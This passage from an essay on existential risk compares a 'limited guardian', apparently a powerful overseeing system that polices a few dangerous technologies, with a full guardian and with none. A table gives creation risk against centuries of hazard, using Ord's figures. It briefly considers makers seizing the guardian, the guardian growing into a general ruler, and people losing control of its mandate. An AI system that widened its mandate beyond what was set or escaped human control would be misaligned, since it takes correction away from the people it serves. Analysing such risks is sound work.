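A limited guardian prevents less than a full one, so it has to be safer to create if it is to beat both alternatives. The table compares it with the full guardian of the running example, which adds a 10 percent risk at its creation and 0.1 percent per century afterward. The limited guardian's hazard rate is 0.33 percent, which is the 0.28 percent calculated above plus 0.05 points for dangers it adds itself, the same allowance the full guardian had.

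| Extra risk of creating the limited guardian | Safer than no guardian after | Less safe than a full guardian after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 centuries | 37 centuries |
| 5% | 8 centuries | 23 centuries |
| 10% | 16 centuries | Immediately |

If the limited guardian's creation risk is 5 percent, it has the lowest total risk of the three options between about 8 and 23 centuries after its creation. Before that, having no guardian is safer, and afterward a full guardian is safer. If the creation risk is above about 7.5 percent, the limited guardian is never the safest option. If the technologies it polices account for only 38 percent of the danger, as Ord's figures without AI suggest, the creation risk has to be below about 3.4 percent for the limited guardian to ever be the safest option.

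So the mandate would have to cut the risk of creating the guardian by at least a quarter, and probably more. It could if the guardian worked through a few bottlenecks and needed only the power to refuse. Rival governments might then accept it, which would lower the risk of war, and its makers would gain less by seizing it. If it needed a full guardian's surveillance and ability to defeat any army, creating it would be nearly as dangerous as creating a full guardian, and the 10 percent row would apply.

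The mandate would also have to stay narrow for the whole window, or the guardian would become a general ruler, a role nobody had designed it for. The listed technologies would have to remain the main danger for at least several centuries, or people would have to keep the list up to date without losing control of it.

People could manage more easily if a limited guardian stopped working, an advantage the table leaves out. But even if half of the 0.05 percentage points of danger it adds came from shutdowns that would actually be harmless, its hazard rate would fall only from 0.33 to 0.305 percent, because most of the remaining risk comes from dangers it was never told to prevent.
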